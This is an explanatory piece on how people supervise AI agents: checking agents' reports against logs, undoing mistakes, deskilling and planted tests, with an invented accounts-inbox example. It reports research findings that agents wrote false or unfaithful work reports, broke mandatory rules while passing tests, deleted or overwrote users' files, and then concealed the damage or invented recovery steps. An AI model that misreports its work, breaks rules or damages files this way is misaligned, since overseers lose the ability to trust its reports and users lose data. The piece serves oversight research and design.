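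A high interruption rate is not always a good sign. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents that fall as progress, and the rise in interruptions among its customers as evidence of active monitoring. These interpretations could both be true, since a better agent needs fewer corrections and a better supervisor notices more of the remaining mistakes. To distinguish these effects, Anthropic would need to know how many bad actions the agent took in each group and how many of those actions people stopped in time.

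The June study gives stronger evidence that some people are better at correcting an agent. It looked at sessions that had run into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. People rated as experts in the task reached a verified success in 15% of these sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of them without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. The comparison accounted for the type and value of the work, among other things.

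Part of this result may be circular. A model rated each person's expertise from the transcript, based partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so someone who rescued a failing session by correcting the agent could have earned a higher rating for doing so. Even so, the study found that knowledge of the subject mattered more than a background in programming. Likewise, the person best able to step in with the accounts inbox is probably the one who knows that there are two suppliers called Hartley, even if a colleague knows the software better.

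## Checking the finished work and undoing mistakes

Some bad actions get past the plan, the approval prompts and anyone watching, and people notice them only after the agent has finished. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it and checking its finished work. A check at the end comes too late to prevent mistakes, but it can limit the damage if someone can still undo them.

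### What to check besides the result

The bookkeeper has to check the result, the actions that produced it, the assumptions behind them, and any side effects. A correct result doesn't show that the agent behaved acceptably. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that ends in the right state after the agent breaks mandatory rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found broken rules in test runs with perfect scores. In 11 instances, the agent skipped a calculator that its instructions required and did the arithmetic itself. A supervisor who checks only the answers won't notice this until the agent gets one wrong.

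Assumptions are harder to see. If two suppliers are called Hartley and the accounts agent assumes that an invoice headed "Hartley" came from the one that writes more often, the payment and the amount will both look normal. Side effects may not appear in the result at all. An agent could overwrite a supplier's phone number while looking up its address, and the payment would still go through correctly.

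### Summaries, screenshots, citations and logs

An agent shows its supervisor a record of its steps, reasons and screenshots, which researchers call a trace. A full list of steps is long, and the one step that matters looks like the others.

An agent's summary of its work is quicker to read than a full log, but it can mislead. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Any summary leaves things out, but the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. The measure is rough, because it compares only broad types of action such as reading and writing. Still, a bookkeeper who approved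 the plan could easily be reassured by such a report even though the agent had not followed it.

A screenshot shows only part of a page at one moment. Magentic-UI sometimes took screenshots before the page had loaded, or cited text further down the page than the screenshot reached. Citations let readers confirm a claim quickly, but direct them only to the evidence the agent used. Someone who follows a link to a ticket price can confirm the price without learning that residents pay less.

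The raw log is the best evidence of what the agent did, because the harness writes it, not the agent. But the log may record a command without its effects, so a script that changes hundreds of files can take up one line. A true entry can also support a false conclusion. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that called a new version "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check of the old one. The paper found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports.

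### Checking the duplicate invoices

Suppose the accounts agent finishes clearing the duplicates and sends this summary, which is invented, like the log below:

> Archived 22 duplicate invoices. The total owed fell by $14,380, exactly the value of the archived copies. Sent and deleted nothing.

It sounds right, and it includes the test that the bookkeeper and the agent agreed on in the plan. The most important claim is that all 22 invoices were duplicates. If so, every archived invoice should have a remaining copy with the same supplier, number and amount, so the bookkeeper filters the log for archived invoices and compares each with the copy the agent kept. Twenty-one match, and the one that doesn't leads the bookkeeper to these entries.

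| Entry | What the log records |
|---|---|
| 12 | Searched unpaid invoices for matching invoice numbers; found 22 pairs |
| 41 | Kept invoice 1182, Moreton Electrical, $915 |
| 42 | Archived invoice 1182, Hartley Paper, $640 |
| 58 | Total owed: $61,250 before, $46,870 after |

Entry 42 contradicts the summary. Two suppliers used the same invoice number, and the agent archived a bill that the firm still owes. Entry 12 shows that the agent compared only the invoice numbers, although the approved plan also required the supplier and amount to match. The agreed test couldn't catch this mistake because archiving any bill reduces the total by that bill's amount, whether or not it is a duplicate.

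Software could have pointed the bookkeeper to the problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such action. No action in this log compares suppliers, so the software would have marked the word "duplicate". Undoing the mistake takes seconds because the plan said to archive invoices, not delete them. If the bookkeeper had found the error after the due date, the firm might also have owed a late fee.

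### Three small studies of people checking an agent

The bookkeeper in this example knew which claim to test. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in Magentic-UI's work when they don't know which claim to test. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

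The first paper used the same pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks as the Magentic-UI trial described earlier, so the two papers probably draw on the same sessions. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got the wrong result on one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

The errors were small but changed the outcome. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the tester believed it, but the cart held only two. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. One person saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and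 decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Nine of the 12 people found the traces wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to what they meant.

The second study tested three shorter presentations of a finished task, all of which the researchers prepared by hand. People could still open the full trace.

| Summary | Contents | Correct on wrong answers | Correct on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
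| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, joined by arrows | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citations | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The specification looks best, but the percentages for wrong answers represent nine, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each format also had its own three tasks, and the specification's may have been easier. People took longest with the specification and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, so some of its advantage may come from the extra checking. Participants liked the list of assumptions, and one ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had failed to find.

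For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and clicking on a requirement or assumption led to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes per task.

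| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

### What samples of 12 can show

Hedges' g, the measure that Vaccaro and colleagues used, is a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

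g = J × (M₂ − M₁) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average times with the old and new interface, s is the standard deviation, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples tending to exaggerate differences. People identified wrong answers 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives −0.67, and multiplying by J brings it to −0.65. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

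The size of g doesn't show how certain the estimate is, and these intervals are wide. The interval for time runs from a very large saving to a slight loss, so the new interface may not save any time. The interval for accuracy includes both a medium-sized decline and a large improvement. Accuracy barely changed for these 12 people, but that isn't evidence that the interface has no effect on accuracy. Researchers comparing two separate groups would need nearly 500 people in each to reliably detect a true effect of 0.18.

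The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the judgements as independent even though the same few people each made several.

The published figures imply that people identified 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new interface. The improvement from 73% to 77% came entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the ordinary trace. The new interface therefore saved people some time on the errors they found, but it didn't help them find more.

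A larger experiment also found that people who miss errors can be confident in the work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of the 71 tasks where the provided checks didn't detect it. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers had told them beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality.

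Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, but experience with agents made no measurable difference.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, six of the 12 participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same.

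Most wrong answers also come from a process that looks reasonable. An agent might visit the aquarium's website, look up prices and multiply them, but guess one of the prices. Its description of the method would be the same as if it had looked them all up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is right 80% of the time, and that its process looks reasonable for 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process should raise the supervisor's confidence only from 80% to 82%. If a bank statement matched the agent's report for 99% of right answers but only 5% of wrong ones, seeing a match should raise it from 80% to 99%.

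*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured how explanations affected people's trust in answers they couldn't check. Participants judged a language model's answers, half of them wrong, to difficult science and mathematics questions. About 25 people saw each explanation format.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
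|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Seeing the model's reasoning made people more willing to accept right answers but no better at rejecting wrong ones. People rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, but they also accepted the most wrong answers when they saw it. Palod and colleagues recommend showing both sides. This is easy to try, but the fall from 54% to 47% is small and could be chance.

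In its report, an agent could present the case against its work as a short list of what it assumed, what it couldn't find and which claims it didn't verify. For the duplicate invoices, "I matched invoices by number only" would have been enough.

### Ways to undo an action

Finding the error helps little if nobody can reverse it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a lasting memory, separates three kinds of undo: reverting what the agent has stored, reversing a partly finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The survey calls the last kind the most important and finds it the rarest. The agent's working text is much easier to restore because, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out, software can always cut off the latest part.

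Four methods cover most of what a firm can do about the outside world.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Software saves a copy of everything, and somebody restores it later | Restoring it also removes good changes made since |
| Version history | Software keeps earlier versions of each file or record | It misses anything it doesn't track, and an agent with enough access can delete it |
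| Delayed execution | The harness holds an action for a set time or until a person confirms it | Urgent work has to wait, and nobody may look before the time is up |
| Compensating action | Somebody takes a new action to offset the old one, such as requesting a refund | Other people may have to cooperate, and some effects remain |

Compensating actions need to run in a fixed order. *POLAR* (2026) traces the usual method to the Saga pattern, a 1987 database design that developers have since adapted for agents. In one adaptation, software prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and, if the task fails, runs these actions in reverse order. Suppose the accounts agent creates a supplier record, enters an invoice under it and schedules a payment. To undo this, the software would cancel the payment, remove the invoice and then delete the record. If it deleted the record first, the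 firm would still have an invoice and a scheduled payment, but neither would be linked to a supplier record.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause harm. If a firm's accounts agent pays an invoice at 2:10 and the firm then restores the agent to its 2:00 state, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay it again. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) mentions a tool that prevents such repeats by recording irreversible effects separately. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's working text and its environment together, and keeps information about earlier attempts so that the agent can avoid repeating a mistake. This works inside a sandbox, but restoring a checkpoint cannot return money the firm has already paid out.

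A firm cannot undo a disclosure, such as an agent emailing payroll records to a supplier. It can replace a leaked password, but an intruder may have used it first. To prevent such leaks, the firm has to require approval before the agent acts or keep the information out of the agent's reach.

### What 290 reports of damaged files show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files on users' own computers. The reports describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. Among the incidents and attacks, agents most often overwrote files (44%) or deleted them (39%), and the rest leaked secrets. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

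Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. In 68% of cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11%, it gave a false account, for example by inventing recovery steps. It acknowledged the harm and apologized in only 21%.

Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports, or 36%. In 80 of these, users had let actions run without an approval prompt, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give users enough information to decide, and some reports involved both problems. The harness was a factor in 218 reports and the model in 168, so better review would have left many of the causes in place.

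These percentages describe only published complaints about agents. People tend to report dramatic losses, and they can't report damage they never noticed. The true share of users who notice harm immediately is therefore almost certainly below the reported 83%.

### Holding changes until someone accepts them

The researchers' remedy, YoloFS, combines delayed execution with snapshots. It sits between the agent and the computer's files. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end, the user sees all the remaining changes, and only the user can accept or discard them. YoloFS also asks the user before the agent reads files in sensitive places.

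The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program that should only have checked the code for errors also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed ten tasks and asked the user before running the command in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the damage as normal, such as when a script copied the source files to a new folder and then deleted the originals. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate was about the same with YoloFS (99%) as without it (98%), and the user had to step in 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9.

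In all 11 damaging tasks the original files survived until the final review, which is an improvement on a prompt that shows only a command. But no people took part in the test, and the researchers count the last three tasks as correctable only because a user could have rejected the changes. The test projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a deleted folder would stand out. A real project can produce thousands of changed files, and the user would have to review the kind of long list in which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants missed errors. The user would also see only changes that had already looked reasonable to the agent.

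YoloFS covers only files, but a similar approach could work for the accounts inbox. The harness could hold outgoing emails for 15 minutes and payments until four o'clock, and keep the old value whenever the agent changes a supplier's record. The bookkeeper could then start with whatever will soon be impossible to undo. At half past three, that would be Hartley Paper's new bank details, because payments go out at four. The archived invoices can wait until tomorrow if none is due today.

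## Keeping supervisors attentive and testing that they are

Holding payments until four o'clock helps only if the bookkeeper can still recognize a wrong one. After a year of letting the agent do the accounts, the bookkeeper may have entered few invoices by hand and may know little about that morning's email.

### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in automated industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate the routine work and leave people to deal with the emergencies. But the routine work kept people in practice and aware of what was going on. The better the automation, the less practice and awareness an operator has when it fails. Failures also tend to need unusual actions, so the operator who handles them should ideally be more skilled than average.

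Skills fade without practice because people recall knowledge less easily when they rarely use it. People also learn these skills only by acting and seeing whether it worked. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later staff would never learn those skills. A bookkeeper who entered Hartley Paper's invoices for ten years knows what a real one looks like, but a successor who has only approved the agent's entries may not.

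Operators also need situation awareness, which means noticing and understanding what matters at the moment. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. Similarly, an expert bookkeeper back from two weeks' holiday still has the skill to spot a forgery but doesn't know which suppliers changed their details last week.

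Telling supervisors to watch more closely doesn't keep them attentive. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

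A separate problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A skilled, well-informed bookkeeper might notice something odd about a supplier's new bank details and approve them anyway because the agent is usually right.

### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that people have to supervise an agent while it works because nobody can test it on everything it might do. Supervising well takes deliberate thought, knowledge of the task and situation awareness. But a long series of routine approvals encourages quick, habitual answers, and delegating the work removes the practice that maintains expertise. They add that careless approvals could do further harm if developers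 use them to train agents.

The argument combines a claim about attention during a session with one about skill over months or years. Mitchell and colleagues support it with several kinds of evidence, some about quite different uses of AI.

| Finding they cite | Type of evidence | How close it is to supervising an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors found fewer growths without AI after using it routinely | Measured before and after | AI pointed things out while the doctor did the examination |
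| People followed wrong advice from an AI | Measured in an experiment | One suggestion at a time, with no agent acting |
| People writing essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity | Measured with EEG | Writing, with no supervision; brain activity isn't a test of skill |
| Developers felt distant from code they had to review | Interviews | Close, but self-reported |
| Users found approving an agent's work dull and hard to keep up with | A blog post and an anonymous Reddit post | Close, but self-reported |

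The medical study measures lost skill most directly. It covered colonoscopies in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) reports that doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared results before and after, so something else that changed over the period could explain the fall. Sánchez concludes that evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't yet show how large or lasting the effect is.

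A Norwegian trial didn't find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors found such polyps more often while using AI (39.5%, up from 31.9%), but after adjustment for differences between patients, they did no better or worse after the AI period than before it.

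The trial doesn't rule out skill loss. For experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in the earlier study. Each doctor also did only 69 to 312 examinations with AI. The doctors in both studies kept doing colonoscopies throughout, whereas a bookkeeper with an agent may stop doing the accounts. Skill loss from supervising agents could therefore be greater.

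Mitchell and colleagues' case for lasting skill loss therefore relies on analogy and on what users say about themselves. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues complained that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." That person may well be right, but people can overestimate or underestimate their own abilities. The claim about attention has better support, including Anthropic's experiment, in which refusals fell over a session.

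A firm should check that its supervisors are attentive without waiting for better evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that scrutiny can weaken long before a failure gets through, so a clean record doesn't show that supervisors are still paying attention.

### Remedies and what they cost

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 possible remedies, drawn mostly from earlier research. They recommend combining several but didn't test the combination. The drawbacks in this table are inferences from how each remedy would work in the accounts inbox.

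| Remedy | In the accounts inbox | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | The bookkeeper decides whether a payment is due before seeing the agent's proposal | It repeats work the firm gave to the agent |
| Batch review | The bookkeeper checks the morning's invoices together | Urgent work waits, and people skim long lists |
| Breaks and rotation | Two people take turns supervising | The firm needs a second trained person |
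| Regular unaided work | The bookkeeper enters some invoices by hand | It is slower and may cause more mistakes |
| Separating the supervisor from whoever profits | Nobody approves a payment that earns them a bonus | The independent person may know less about the case |

Recording a view first is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people stay close to the first answer they see. The firm can also compare the recorded view with the agent's proposal later. But Bainbridge describes a study in which a system performed worse with computer help, because operators made the decisions anyway and then also had to check the computer. The firm should probably reserve this step for large payments and changed bank details.

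Reviewing an agent's actions in batches helps supervisors catch mistakes that are visible only by comparison. For example, two invoices numbered 1182 from different suppliers look harmless one at a time but odd side by side. Batch review also interrupts supervisors less often. It works well for tasks that can wait, such as archiving, but badly for a payment that has to go out within the hour.

Rotation gives people a rest, but the person taking over lacks situation awareness at first. If two people swap every two hours in an eight-hour day, there are three handovers. Bainbridge's lower figure for building up a picture of what is happening is 15 minutes, so they would spend 45 minutes a day catching up. A good written summary from the outgoing person could shorten this.

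Bainbridge suggests letting operators practise unaided work by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If an invoice takes three minutes, handling ten a day unaided would take the bookkeeper half an hour. The firm should choose them at random so that the bookkeeper gets difficult cases as well as easy ones. Forgeries are too rare to practise on this way, so the bookkeeper would need simulated ones. No simulation can cover a fraud that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends also teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. One such strategy for a bookkeeper would be to confirm any unexpected change by calling a phone number the firm already had.

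Separating roles is hardest in a small firm, where the owner profits from everything and the bookkeeper may be the only other person in the office. The owner can still avoid rewarding the bookkeeper for approving more. Mitchell and colleagues point out that role separation, breaks and rotation keep working even when a supervisor's judgement has begun to decline, because they don't depend on the supervisor noticing the decline. Training people to be sceptical relies on their judgement, and Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled doctors who had been taught about AI's weaknesses.

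### Making people think before they accept

Recording one's own view first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision to make the person think. Doctors and pilots use checklists for the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong a quarter of the time.

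Some participants saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or choose an answer before seeing them and then decide whether to change it. The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove when the AI was wrong.

| | Right choice | Followed the AI | Another mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
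| With a forcing step | 27% | 48% | 26% |
| No AI | 49% | – | 51% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing steps more than tripled the share of right choices, but people with no AI still did much better. Over all the questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with the AI and forcing steps, 56% with the AI alone and 42% with no AI. Because the overall share barely rose, forcing steps probably made people slightly worse at accepting good advice. That could be a fair trade for a bookkeeper if the bad advice concerns a $20,000 payment and the good advice concerns where to file an invoice.

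The three steps didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that recording a view first works better than waiting. People found the system more complex with forcing steps, though not more mentally demanding. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. People's ratings were a poor guide to how well a design protected them, as was the feeling of control in Yan's experiment.

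In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to supervising an agent. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group first answered questions about the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

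People who considered the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered a changed step accepted the most. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. Doing both was no better than considering the assumptions alone. People nevertheless rated the changed-step questions as more helpful. The paper's adjusted analysis gives contradictory results. For example, people judged faulty drafts more accurately than sound ones in that analysis, but less accurately in the raw figures.

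Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking supervisors "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments. Ghosh and colleagues' experiment weakly supports this, but it didn't test whether the question still works after weeks of use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, also finds that attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results.

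### Will people adapt, or will better tools be enough?

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines and autocomplete, and that firms could therefore waste money designing around problems that will pass. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorize actions within a plan already under way, which is much harder to follow. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

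The comparison with search engines is their best reply, but people can learn to check better. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. The improvement may come from the feedback or from practice at the tasks. Having used agents a lot didn't help. So bookkeepers may adapt too, but probably only if somebody tells them what they missed.

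Mitchell and colleagues argue that clearer explanations, better traces and fuller logs can solve only part of the problem, although several of their own remedies are tools. They say that people need judgement to use an explanation, and that an explanation can be wrong or can make people trust an answer more than they should. Better tools also can't give a tired supervisor a break or remove a conflict of interest.

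This reply is right about breaks and conflicts of interest, but it leaves open how much could be gained from better tools. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a better prompt more than halved approvals of unsafe requests. That is a larger improvement than anyone has shown for rotation or unaided work with agents. A firm with little money should probably improve its prompts first, then test whether its supervisors still miss too much.

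### How to plant a test

A planted test is an error that somebody inserts to see whether the supervisor catches it. Mitchell and colleagues call these tests canaries and cite research on airport baggage screening, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The dangerous command in Anthropic's coding study was a planted test.

For the accounts inbox, a tester other than the bookkeeper could proceed like this:

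1. Write the tests from realistic cases, such as a forged change of bank details, a payment to the wrong Hartley or a duplicate invoice. Include easy and hard ones.
2. Tell the bookkeeper that tests will appear, but not when.
3. Show each test at a random time in an ordinary approval prompt. The harness must block the action whatever the bookkeeper answers.
4. Record the decision and the reason for it, then say that it was a test.

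Supervisors' test results depend heavily on how difficult the errors are. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 8% of the hidden faults in one task and 75% in another. A tester could make almost any supervisor look good or bad by choosing easy or hard errors, so a firm that wants to compare results from month to month has to keep the mix of easy and hard errors similar.

Asking why the bookkeeper refused a change shows whether they understood the problem. A bookkeeper might refuse a forged change because it arrived on a Friday afternoon, and that reason wouldn't protect the firm from one that arrived on Monday. In 35 of the 71 tasks with a hidden fault, participants produced evidence that should have exposed it, but in five of those 35 they misread the evidence. If the bookkeeper wants to phone the supplier before deciding, the tester should count that as a catch and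 end the test before the call.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling operators afterwards which errors were planted reduces this risk, but tests can still change the behaviour they measure. Among the 50 riskier actions a day, a real bad one turns up about every two days, so planting one error a day would triple the number of bad requests the bookkeeper sees and could make them more alert than usual. Tests also use up some of the bookkeeper's attention, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats as a limited budget, and leave less for real prompts.

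The extra alertness may not last. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so this is only weak evidence. If larger studies find the same, a firm should use planted tests to measure attention, and shouldn't expect an occasional one to keep the bookkeeper alert all week.

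### What to measure

Catching errors is only part of supervision. In the talk *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, Tamkin (2024) called for measuring how much people's skills decay and how easily they can take back control. A firm can cover most of this with four measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Planted errors caught ÷ planted errors shown | Whether the supervisor notices bad actions |
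| False refusal rate | Legitimate requests refused ÷ legitimate requests shown | Whether the supervisor blocks too much |
| Time to intervene | Time from the first visible sign of trouble until the agent stops | Whether the supervisor can act before the harm is permanent |
| Recovery success | Drills that end with everything correct ÷ all drills | Whether the supervisor can take over and repair the damage |

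The share of planted errors a supervisor catches and the rate of false refusals need to be considered together, because a supervisor who refused every request would catch every planted error. To estimate false refusals, someone has to review a sample of refused requests again and decide which were legitimate.

The last two need drills on a copy of the accounts, where mistakes can't reach a supplier or the bank. Suppose the agent starts merging the records of the two suppliers called Hartley. Timing starts when the first invoice appears under the wrong name and ends when the agent takes no further action. The bookkeeper then has to finish the job by hand. The drill succeeds only if every invoice is under the right supplier and nobody gets paid twice.

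A median can hide a dangerous delay. If nine drills take four minutes each and the tenth takes five hours, the median is still four minutes. But if a forged change at noon leads to a payment at four, a five-hour delay would lose the firm the money. The firm should also report how many drills ended before the deadline.

Drills can also test unaided skill. Every few months, the bookkeeper could process a set of invoices without the agent, and the firm could compare the errors with those in earlier sets of similar difficulty. This would show whether the bookkeeper is losing skill in the way that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

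### How many tests are enough

Suppose the bookkeeper catches three of 20 planted errors. The observed detection rate is 15%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 36% (the 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). If the bookkeeper catches 18 of 20, the observed rate is 90%, with an interval of about 70% to 97%.

Those intervals don't overlap, so 20 tests are enough to tell very poor supervision from good supervision. They aren't enough to establish that a supervisor catches 90% of errors. The number of tests needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is roughly

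n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a rate near 90% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 138 tests, so the firm should plan on 140. At one test per working day, that takes nearly seven months, during which the bookkeeper's attention and the agent may both change. Testing more often would give an answer sooner but make errors unrealistically common.

A small firm can aim to answer a simpler question, such as whether its supervisors' detection rate is clearly above 50%. Catching 15 of 20 tests would be just enough to show this, because the confidence interval around that 75% rate runs from about 53% to 89%. A company with 14 supervisors could get 140 results in ten working days by testing each person once a day, but the average might hide one supervisor who misses nearly everything.

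A poor test result should change what the agent is allowed to do. Zhu and Cai propose widening an agent's scope only where evidence shows, among other things, that people or systems can detect failures and recover from them safely. With a detection rate of 15%, the firm shouldn't rely on approval prompts as its main protection against fraud. It could lower the payment limit, lengthen the delay before money is sent, or have a second person confirm new bank details by phone.

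### Why approval rates and review times mislead

Approval rates and review times are poor substitutes for planted tests, even though the software already records them. For example, suppose two supervisors each answer 1,000 prompts, ten of which are bad. If one refuses exactly those ten, and the other approves them but refuses ten legitimate requests, both have an approval rate of 99%.

Review time is slightly more informative but easy to misread. Four seconds may be enough to approve the monthly rent payment, and a prompt may stay open for two minutes because the phone rang. Other signs of activity are no better. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent less of their time typing when they fixed a hidden fault, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Counting keystrokes would have made them look less attentive. The researchers also recorded gaze, heart rate and breathing,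 and none of these reliably identified who would catch a fault.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at patterns instead, such as review times that fall while approvals stay constant, or a supervisor who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. Such a pattern is a good reason to run more planted tests, but it doesn't prove inattention, since supervisors also get faster as they learn the job. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people adjust to any measure that becomes a target. If the bookkeeper learns that quick approvals look bad, the bookkeeper can improve the statistics by leaving each prompt open for 30 seconds, without reading any more of it.

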